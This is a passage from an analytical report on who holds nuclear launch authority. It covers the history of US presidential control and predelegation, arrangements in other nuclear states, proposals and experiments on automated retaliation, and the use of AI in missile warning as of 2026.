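The Navy study and the studies of need for closure are not enough to conclude that fear opens discussion and haste closes it, because their groups took turns differently. The Navy trainees never talked to their partners, and each partner had an equal turn on every slide, so nobody could dominate a conversation. The groups in the studies of need for closure had to share out speaking time themselves. The State Department study does fit that pattern, since officials there coordinated more when the danger was greater and consulted fewer people when time was short.

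When a group hears from everyone, members have to wait while others speak and may forget what they wanted to say, as Post, De Smet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* They ran simulated emergencies with 72 teams. Some leaders encouraged members to share information and opinions, and others gave direction and structure. Teams with participative leaders made more accurate decisions in unfamiliar emergencies, while teams with directive leaders were more accurate and faster in familiar ones.

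A missile warning is hard to place in this scheme. Officers rehearse the procedure often, so the steps are familiar, which favours a directive leader. But no president has faced a confirmed nuclear attack, and a false alarm may have a cause that nobody rehearsed. From the work of Post and colleagues, one would expect open discussion to help most in judging whether the warning is true, and firm direction to help most in carrying out a decision already made.

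Switching between the two ways of working also causes problems. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* reports on 93 four-person teams in a command-and-control simulation. Teams that moved from a decentralized structure to a centralized one had more trouble adapting than teams that moved in the other direction. A government that planned to consult widely and hand the decision to one person if time ran out would attempt the harder change in the middle of a crisis.

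### What carries over to heads of government

None of these experiments put a head of government under a real deadline, and most participants faced no serious consequences for a mistake. Two conclusions still seem likely to hold because they depend little on who the participants are.

Evidence that frightened leaders are open to advice does not show that anyone can stop them. The higher-ranked trainees accepted more of their partner's answers under stress, but each still made the final choice himself. A president could likewise follow the defense secretary's advice completely on one question and ignore it on the next.

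A short decision window also limits how many advisers a leader can hear, however much advice the leader wants. The Navy results can illustrate this, although judging checkerboards is far from judging an attack. Suppose that one of eleven advisers has noticed a flaw in the warning. A calm leader hears all eleven and accepts the objection 27 percent of the time. A frightened leader accepts it 40 percent of the time when it is raised, but has time for only three advisers. If those three are chosen at random, the objection succeeds in 3/11 × 40 percent, or about 11 percent, of cases. The frightened leader would have to hear at least eight of the eleven for the objection to succeed as often as it does with the calm leader.

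In practice, leaders call on people they trust, and procedures reserve speaking time for people with particular jobs. Post and colleagues' results suggest using some of that time to ask who knows something the others do not, at least when the situation is new. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than 100 studies for American military research agencies. They considered it well established that people under time pressure weigh fewer alternatives and more often choose wrongly. They found no settled answer on which organisational structure works best in a crisis, so they advised detecting crises early and doing everything possible to extend the time before a decision.

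## Who has held nuclear launch authority since 1945

Presidents took control of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, when American bombers needed weeks to prepare for war. They gave some of that control away in the 1950s, when they began to fear a sudden attack. This history does not fit well with the idea that the United States gave one person sole authority because a missile attack would leave only minutes to decide, too little time for a committee.

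### Truman takes control

Harry Truman had little effective authority over the first atomic bombings. Knight-Boyle reports that the first memo he read about the bomb's development, in April 1945, was already written on the assumption that the United States would use it against Japan. In July, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the order to attack, and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. The order listed four target cities, made the exact date depend on the weather and authorized the use of further bombs as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki required no new decision from Washington. Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision had been his, but Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

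On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which gave Truman a diplomatic reason to stop. He also told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

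A year later, the Atomic Energy Act moved the weapons from the army to a civilian commission. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of military custody in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The bombs had no locks at the time, so anyone who held one could set it off. In September, the National Security Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. No statute assigns that decision to the president. Wellerstein points out that the 1946 act lets the president transfer weapons to the military but does not specify who may order their use.

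President Truman kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to himself because he trusted civilians more than generals with them, not because an attack had to be launched quickly. In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, planned on 40 to 45 days to go to war, and its commander said in 1948 that a single bomber might need five days to take off. Truman could have spent a week consulting his cabinet and leaders of Congress without delaying an attack. Presidential control was meant in 1948 to make an attack harder to launch, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) describes today's system as designed to remove obstacles to a president launching one.

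Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. In a secret 1943 agreement, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, but the 1946 act ended their nuclear cooperation. In 1950, after Truman spoke publicly about using the bomb in Korea, Prime Minister Clement Attlee went to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later presidents promised more, with exceptions. NATO guidelines of 1962, for example, committed the United States and Britain to consult their allies "if time permits". A president could therefore skip consultation when time was short, but Truman had rejected any binding duty to consult even when there was plenty of time.

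### Eisenhower's permission in advance

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953. By then American planners feared a surprise nuclear attack, and they had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces. Dwight Eisenhower raised the problem with the National Security Council in February 1956, asking whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not use every weapon he had.

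Later that year, Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. His authorisation of May 1957 applied the same principle to other kinds of attack, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions for senior commanders. According to a chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved them in late 1959 for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. (The Archive is a private research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.)

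Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the attacks that could justify a nuclear response:

- a submarine firing missiles at the United States
- an air or missile attack on a major American force
- a major assault on foreign territory that major American forces occupied
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

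A commander could act only if he had no time or no means to get a decision from the president or a stand-in, and his permission lapsed as soon as he could reach one of them. Eisenhower also insisted that a commander retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States must know that the attack had really happened. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft from February 1957, limited commanders to the weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A president who regained contact might therefore still have stopped the bombers, though he could not have recalled missiles.

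These conditions left much to the commander's judgment. The instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad, except where they mentioned missiles. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the general commanding American forces in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

In June 1958, Eisenhower said that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He repeatedly tightened the wording. In November 1959, he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they understood it in the same way, but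 each commander could still act without a colleague's agreement.

Speed was one reason for delegating. By 1957, Strategic Air Command could go to war in two hours, about 1/500 of the time it had needed in the late 1940s. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS on presidents and sole authority, suggests that Eisenhower's career as a general made him more comfortable with trusting commanders. His government's policy also treated nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal, whereas Truman had said that they were not military weapons.

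### Bundy's warning and the Furtherance orders

John F. Kennedy inherited these instructions. In January 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Soviet attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

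Bundy was concerned that a commander might decide badly. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, raised a different objection in January 1963, that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. Yet in March 1964, McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, and Johnson did. While campaigning for election that year, Johnson told a crowd that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility" for using nuclear weapons.

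By 1964, the instructions had the code name Furtherance. According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), they required commanders to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if only one of the two countries had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

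On 14 October 1968, at a meeting mostly about Vietnam, Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously asked him to change these orders. The new version allowed commanders to limit their response, aim it at the country responsible and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said about the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

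The revision took away commanders' permission to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and Knight-Boyle treats it as a major reduction in the authority they held in advance. But it gave them more to decide in a nuclear attack. Before 1968, a general would have given the order, but his instructions had already settled whom to attack and on what scale. After the revision, he would have had to work out who was responsible and how much force was enough, possibly with Washington destroyed and very little information.

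The documents also show some confusion about who came next. According to an aide's notes from a March 1964 meeting, the power would pass to McNamara if commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president. There was no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. In an attack, a general seeking orders might have called the wrong person.

### Why authority returned to the president

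Short decision windows do not always push authority down the chain of command. During the missile age, presidents gradually took back the launch authority Eisenhower had delegated, even though intercontinental missiles can arrive in about half an hour, while bombers take hours. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that leaders had come to see that the risks of predelegation outweighed the benefits. Better communications and early warning made it practical to act on that judgment.

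Good communications can return launch decisions to a leader even as weapons become faster. A leader can order a response before an attack lands only if the warning time is longer than the time needed to reach the leader and send out the order. Suppose that radar detects bombers an hour before they arrive, but officers need 90 minutes to find the president and pass on a decision. The government must then either let a commander decide or give up responding before the bombs fall. Now suppose that satellites detect missiles 30 minutes before impact, and that reaching the president and sending out the order take five minutes each. The president then has up to 20 minutes to assess the warning and decide.

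Early in his presidency, Kennedy asked what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike. According to Kos and Gibbons, such questions led to the practice of keeping an aide near him with the "football", the briefcase that holds the strike options. In September 1994, Russian president Boris Yeltsin suggested to Bill Clinton that they both get rid of their briefcases. Clinton discouraged the idea because he considered the football an important symbol of civilian control over the military, according to a record published by the National Security Archive (2018).

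Coded locks and a two-person rule also meant that commanders could no longer rely on physical possession of a nuclear weapon to use it. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons at NATO commands, to guard against foreign attackers, a disturbed individual, or American and allied forces acting without orders under stress. His administration also required at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone had access to a nuclear weapon.

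Missile submarines were the last forces to get locks, which fits this explanation, since they are the hardest to reach. The military finished installing devices that prevented a launch without an outside code in 1997. Until then, a submarine crew cut off from the capital was able to fire its missiles without permission, whether or not it had the authority.

The last known formal predelegation of authority to use nuclear weapons was to the commander of NORAD. Lewis and Tertrais (*The Finger on the Button*, 2019) write that from 1965 the commander could use low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory and waters, but only under strict conditions and after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. That authority, which ended in 1992, was much narrower than Eisenhower's instructions, which had allowed retaliation against the Soviet Union.

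Nobody outside government can be sure that predelegation ended in 1992. Lewis and Tertrais date the delegation to the main combat commanders from 1957 to 1968, but documents Burr published show that the Pentagon issued the revised Furtherance orders at the end of 1968. Bruce Blair found evidence that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998, unnamed sources said that parts of it still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any form of it survived.

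He says plans to preserve the line of succession may have replaced the delegation of launch authority to generals. Under these plans, if an attack kills the president, the authority passes to another civilian. Jimmy Carter made sure that his vice president had a nuclear football, and since 1980 one senior official in the line of succession has stayed away whenever the rest of the leadership gathers in one place. The decision still belongs to one person at a time, but an enemy would have to kill or cut off many people to prevent anyone from making it.

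This arrangement relies on officials knowing who is in charge. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, the president's authentication card ended up in a hospital bag with his clothes, and the vice president was in Texas. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger slightly raised the readiness of crews on alert at bomber bases by restricting them to their alert areas. Secretary of State Alexander Haig argued with him about it and then told reporters, wrongly, that the Constitution put him next in line after the vice president. No attack was under way, so the confusion did no harm.

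### How presidents consulted

Kos and Gibbons examined how each president from Truman to Biden dealt with sole authority and found that presidents usually asked for advice but did not always follow it. In 1954, when some members of his administration considered using nuclear weapons to help the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, Eisenhower answered, "You boys must be crazy." During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's committee of advisers met 42 times, with the vice president attending 37 of the meetings. The Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing of the Soviet missile sites, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade and secret diplomacy.

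In both cases, as Truman had intended, the president restrained advisers who wanted to use more force. Truman had assumed that civilian leaders would be slower than generals to use the bomb, and Wellerstein thinks he was probably right at least through the 1960s.

In 1974, shortly before Richard Nixon resigned, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told military officials to inform him or Henry Kissinger before acting on an emergency order from the president. Schlesinger had no legal power to impose this check, and nobody knows whether officers would have followed it in a crisis. The president's formal authority had not changed, but for a short time the agreement of a second or third person might have mattered in practice.

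Presidents also had less control over the war plans than their formal authority implied. A president could order a nuclear war alone, but military planners largely determined what kind of war it would be until the second half of the 1980s. When military leaders briefed Nixon on the plans, the smallest attack available used 1,750 nuclear weapons. He ordered limited options in January 1974, but the plan the military issued in 1976 contained none. Civilian officials who asked for details of the targets were told, sometimes after months, that they had no need to know. Officials made sure that the president would have truly limited options only after 1985, when a civilian office under Franklin Miller took charge of targeting policy.

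Jimmy Carter provides the study's clearest sign that a short decision window reduced consultation. In October 1977, he became the first president to take part in a nuclear war game, which simulated an incoming attack by land-based missiles. Afterwards, he appears to have reduced the number of people on the secure call. Much of the record remains classified, so his reasons are partly a guess. But he had more technical knowledge of nuclear matters than any other president and prepared unusually carefully, and he seems to have wanted to consult fewer people when he practised deciding under time pressure.

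The other examples are weak evidence about a launch under attack, because those presidents had days or longer to decide. The seven minutes in Blair's timeline would have been too short for even one of Kennedy's ordinary committee meetings. Kos and Gibbons argue that some consultation would still be unavoidable, because an emergency conference would come before any order. But in some exercises Blair described, only the president and one general took part in that conference.

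### Other nuclear states

If the time leaders have to decide determined how many people control nuclear weapons, countries that face similar threats should have similar arrangements. The table compares the arrangements in seven countries, using 2019 descriptions by Lewis and Tertrais and by Wellerstein.

| Country | Who can order nuclear use | Whose agreement may also be necessary | Public evidence |
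|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody's | Strong: official documents and testimony |
| Russia | President | Defence minister or chief of the General Staff | Official on the president's role; uncertain on the others |
| Britain | Prime minister | Nobody's | Official on the prime minister's role; less clear on consultation |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff, who reportedly holds half the codes | Accounts leave his exact role unclear |
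| China | Heads of two civilian committees, a single person in 2019 | Nobody else's, as far as outsiders know | Weak: mostly outside analysis |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unknown | Office known, procedure unclear |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, since 2010 | Unknown | Office known, procedure unclear |

Russia is the most useful comparison because a missile takes about as long to fly from America to Russia as from Russia to America. Russian military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but the defence minister also has a briefcase for authorising a launch, and the chief of the General Staff probably has one too. Wellerstein reports a belief that at least two of the three must take part, though outsiders do not know whether the president must be one of them. If that is right, Russia and America require different numbers of people to agree to a launch,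 despite having a similar amount of time to decide. But the second Russian official may only confirm that an order is genuine, in which case the difference would be small.

Lewis and Tertrais think Russia inherited strict central control from the Soviet Union, which delegated no launch authority in advance except through Perimeter, its backup system for retaliating if the leadership was destroyed. The United States faced a similar threat in the late 1950s and gave launch authority to its generals. Trust between politicians and the military probably influenced these choices as much as the flight times of incoming weapons did.

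British governments traditionally decide in cabinet, and during the Cold War ministers reportedly expected to decide on nuclear use together. But the prime minister could act alone on the government's behalf, and the best-informed experts say that only the prime minister can activate the codes. One military and one civilian official authenticate the order, which makes it harder to fake, but they have no right to judge whether it is wise.

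In China, the leaders of two committees must both authorise nuclear use, but one man led both when Wellerstein wrote, so one person could meet the requirement alone. Israel reportedly requires its prime minister and defence minister to agree, and has another minister take the second role if one person holds both posts.

India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles fired between them could arrive much sooner than missiles fired between the United States and Russia. The two countries would be a good test of whether the shortest decision times produce the most concentrated authority, but the public record does not show whether anyone in either country can formally veto a prime minister's order.

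## Automatic retaliation

A government that expects to have too little time to answer an attack can choose its response beforehand and build a machine to carry it out, so that nobody has to make a decision under a deadline. The Furtherance orders also settled much of the American response in advance, but a general still had to judge whether the conditions held, and he could have refused to act. Full automation removes both that judgment and the chance of refusal. The closest known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Westerners often call the Dead Hand.

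### Perimeter

Perimeter began as a communications system. In the early 1970s, Soviet planners feared that an enemy would jam the links to their missile forces. According to Missilery.info's *Command Missile System*, they thought of putting a powerful transmitter on a missile, which would send launch commands after it was fired. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how these command missiles could send orders directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

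The system's reputation comes from a reserve command post that could act if the leadership was gone. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command" from their briefcases. This launched nothing, but it connected the forces and allowed the reserve post to order a launch only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

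Accounts differ on who or what would have acted then. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes duty officers in deep concrete globes who could launch the command missiles. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise describes launch authority passing to a lower-level official in a bunker. But *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites Hoffman for the claim that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders gave the order. The accounts are compatible if officers made the last decision and machines passed it on.

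Podvig writes that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers had. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode that they would have switched on in a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea had too little support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian missile general, has described it as "improved" and "functioning", but according to Warrior Maven, it is unclear what he meant by either word.

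Perimeter may have made an early launch less likely. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could send the preliminary command and wait, and if no warheads landed, there would be no war. A leader who expected to die in the attack could also rely on somebody else to retaliate. The Soviet Union could wait because its plans required few surviving weapons. According to one document Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

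Waiting was also dangerous. While the preliminary command was in force, an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications breakdown could have convinced a few officers that their government was dead. Russia may also be less willing to wait now. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed using nuclear weapons on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks Russia probably still prefers to wait, since its reasons for doing so have not changed.

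### The case for an American system

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have worked on American nuclear forces for decades, argue that new weapons will leave a president no time to decide. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and destroy the command links before the main attack. On Blair's timeline, officers might not reach the president until the ninth minute, so a hypersonic missile could strike before they did.

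This argument is stronger for the president than for the silos. At Mach 5, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. A submarine could get that close to Washington, but the interior silos are farther than that from any ocean. The new weapons therefore mainly threaten to kill or cut off the leader, which is the danger Perimeter's designers had in mind.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, propose a system in which a new president would, soon after the election, go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to that earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch on automatic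 mode and tell the adversary it had been switched on.

The best argument for this plan is that it could lead to a better decision. Today's president might have to choose within minutes, frightened and without practice. A president who chose in peacetime could spend weeks on the decision, hear objections and revise it. More people would have a real say than on any emergency call, and in manual mode the president could still reject the earlier choice.

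To guard against mistakes, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms of different design check the same data and call in a human if they disagree. But different designs do not protect against bad data that every algorithm receives. Suppose three algorithms each make a false detection once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a billion cases. If instead a tenth of each one's errors come from a faulty satellite feed that they share, this will happen about once in 10,000 cases.

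### Submarines, false alarms and second thoughts

Submarines can fire long after an attack, so a country that has them can retaliate without deciding in minutes or automating the launch. Lowther and McGiffin list a stronger second-strike force as an alternative, along with attacking first on intelligence of an imminent strike and deploying equally fast weapons near the adversary. They object that absorbing an attack before responding means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership. But an automatic launch would not stop warheads already in flight, so it would save those lives only if the threat of it deterred the attack. Submarines that can certainly retaliate pose much the same threat.

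An automated system could guarantee that submarine crews receive an order to retaliate, but so could designated successors and protected command posts. The case for automation would be stronger if submarines became easy to find. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers whether future AI could make that happen.

False alarms are a greater danger in Lowther and McGiffin's American proposal than in Perimeter. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missile launches from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Perimeter's reserve post could have acted only after real explosions. The American proposal's automatic mode would respond to weapons in flight, so a convincing false alarm could start a war before anyone had checked for damage. Lowther and McGiffin also concede that software cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play the way AlphaGo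 Zero learned Go.

Even a correct warning might call for restraint. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have left a single nuclear detonation unanswered, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident. People writing rules in peacetime could provide for this case, but not for cases they fail to imagine. A president on a call can learn at the last minute that the missile came from a mutinous crew, or that the enemy government is trying to apologise. Such news could affect an automatic system's response only if its designers had built a way for the system to receive it, or if somebody could still switch the system off.

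### Why giving up control can help in bargaining

Automation could also serve a government that wants to frighten others into giving way. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The target of a threat should give in if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that defiance brings a nuclear attack, *L* is the loss from that attack and *C* is the cost of giving in. If a nuclear attack would be 20 times as bad as giving in, the target should yield once *p* exceeds 5 percent. Suppose it thinks that a human leader would carry out the threat 3 percent of the time, because most leaders would lose their nerve. It should then call the bluff. If a machine that never loses its nerve raises the figure to 10 percent, it should yield.

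The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz see automated launch as closer to throwing out the wheel than giving launch authority to junior officers is, because the officers can still decide not to fire.

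A commitment to retaliate automatically works as a deterrent only if the adversary knows about it and can still back down. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, so any deterrence from Perimeter depended on what Americans found out on their own. If both sides automate retaliation, neither can back down when something goes wrong.

### Testing the threat on the British

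Schwartz and Horowitz tested this logic with three British samples. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people remain in control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically once Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

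Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants in the first study explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They left this out of the later studies because a real system might have an override. Members of the public read one of the two versions, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected risk of accidental use |
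|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

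The MPs' results are the most relevant to real governments and the hardest to interpret. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. The automated threat made the MPs less willing to defy Russia, but they did not find it more believable, which in theory is why automation should have this effect. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

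The first public sample poses another problem for the theory. Automation increased the expected risk of a nuclear attack if NATO defied Putin, but it increased the expected risk of an accident by about as much even if NATO complied. Complying would therefore have removed no more danger than it would have without automation, so respondents who weighed only the risks had no new reason to favor it. Opposition to defiance still rose. People may have reacted to the overall danger, or assumed that Russia would turn the system off once it had won.

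*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how the MPs responded to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an automated nuclear threat moved them 0.56 points toward backing down on a seven-point scale. An explicit threat under human control moved them 0.39 points, so Putin could have achieved most of the effect without automation. In a simple count of supporters, automation accounts for a larger share of the effect, about 9 points of a 13-point fall. The sample of 117 MPs is too small to establish how much automation adds.

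### What persuades and what is safe

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the automated system was real. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss what would happen without that confirmation. A government would be unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and would be tempted to claim to have automated without building anything. They think other states might still believe a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust the military, and that moderate suspicion could be enough. Schwartz and Horowitz call the shifts in opinion meaningful but modest, and advise nuclear states to strengthen their second-strike forces rather than automate. Russia is the obvious worry because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public pledge to keep humans in control.

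A bluff of this kind would be safer than the real machine and, if believed, just as persuasive. Safeguards such as an override, a delay or a human check make a real system safer but less persuasive, because they give the adversary reason to hope that somebody will stop it. A government therefore cannot use evidence that automated threats frighten people to judge whether the machine would work properly.

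The conflict is less severe for a system that retaliates only after an attack. An adversary that has destroyed a capital has little reason to expect mercy from the survivors, so adding a human check to such a system barely reduces its credibility. In the experiments, Putin threatened to start a nuclear war over conventional fighting in Estonia, a threat that a person would have much stronger reasons to abandon.

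### Who holds authority over an automatic response

An automatic system gives effective authority to the people who write its rules and switch it on. In Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the president does both and keeps sole authority, with advisers contributing beforehand. Everyone who could have questioned the order during an attack, from the secretary of defense to the missile crews, loses that chance. The president loses it too if the attack comes too fast for anyone to switch the system off.

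Programmers gain influence too, because somebody must define which scenario is "closest" to a real attack. Suppose the president has approved a small nuclear response to 5 warheads on remote bases and a huge one to 200 warheads on cities. The real attack then has 50 warheads, all aimed at cities, so it is closer to the first scenario by number and to the second by target. The engineer who decided years earlier how to weigh number against target has chosen which response is used, perhaps without the president knowing there was a choice.

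The Soviet arrangement probably spread authority more widely at the start, since several leaders had to agree on the preliminary command, and then left the rest to a few officers in a bunker. A democracy could go further and have its legislature debate and vote on the rules. It could also require several officials to agree before anyone switched the system on, and let any one of them switch it off.

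That last safeguard would weaken the threat. If each of three officials had an independent 30 percent chance of switching the system off before it fired, the chance of it staying on would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent. With one official, it would be 70 percent. A government that wanted others to believe its threat would have a reason to let as few people as possible switch the system off.

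## Whether AI in missile warning gives leaders more time

American officials who want AI in nuclear command generally reject automatic launch. They want software to process warnings faster so that the president has more time to decide. That would help only if the time saved went to the president, and if the president could trust the faster warning as much as the slower one.

### From sensor to screen

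The first task is to find a launch in the sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could help. A program can compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile.

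Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one description of an object. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to fuse data quickly enough to confirm threats sooner and to help tell warheads from decoys. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, looks further ahead to a network in which AI passes a missile's track from one American or allied radar to another and maintains it despite jamming or the loss of a station.

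Threat assessment means judging what the tracks represent, such as whether a rising rocket is an attack, a test or a satellite launch. Agahi thinks AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to identify which ones are threats. Analysts on the warning teams currently supply that context.

According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of many signal paths an enemy had compromised. Better routing could let the president decide slightly later, though it would not speed up the warning.

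### What is in use in 2026

Mishra and Reiner point out that some uses of AI in missile warning are old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programmed rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centers. The government was probably exploring machine learning as well, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative models like ChatGPT. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, from January 2025, describes nuclear command as "off-limits" to military AI experiments. The two accounts are compatible if *ChatNC3* does not count rule-based programs as AI.

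Strategic Command has said more about its plans for AI than about its equipment. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, announced in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024) that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, urgent situations. He added that AI must never make the decisions. In his March 2025 statement to Congress, the command's first to include a section on AI in NC3, he called AI "central" to modernising the system. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, because programs often fail to mature and agencies do not share their data.

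Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has already begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. But the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network, so these partnerships are weak evidence about AI in missile warning.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that integrating AI into nuclear systems was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Old equipment is one obstacle. The specialists at the workshop noted that much of the American system is too old to run AI in operations.

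A September 2026 request to industry gives the most detailed public picture of what the Pentagon wants next. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a planned "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports. It would have to show results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or directly into automated command systems. The Pentagon was still looking for a product, and companies had until 24 September to respond.

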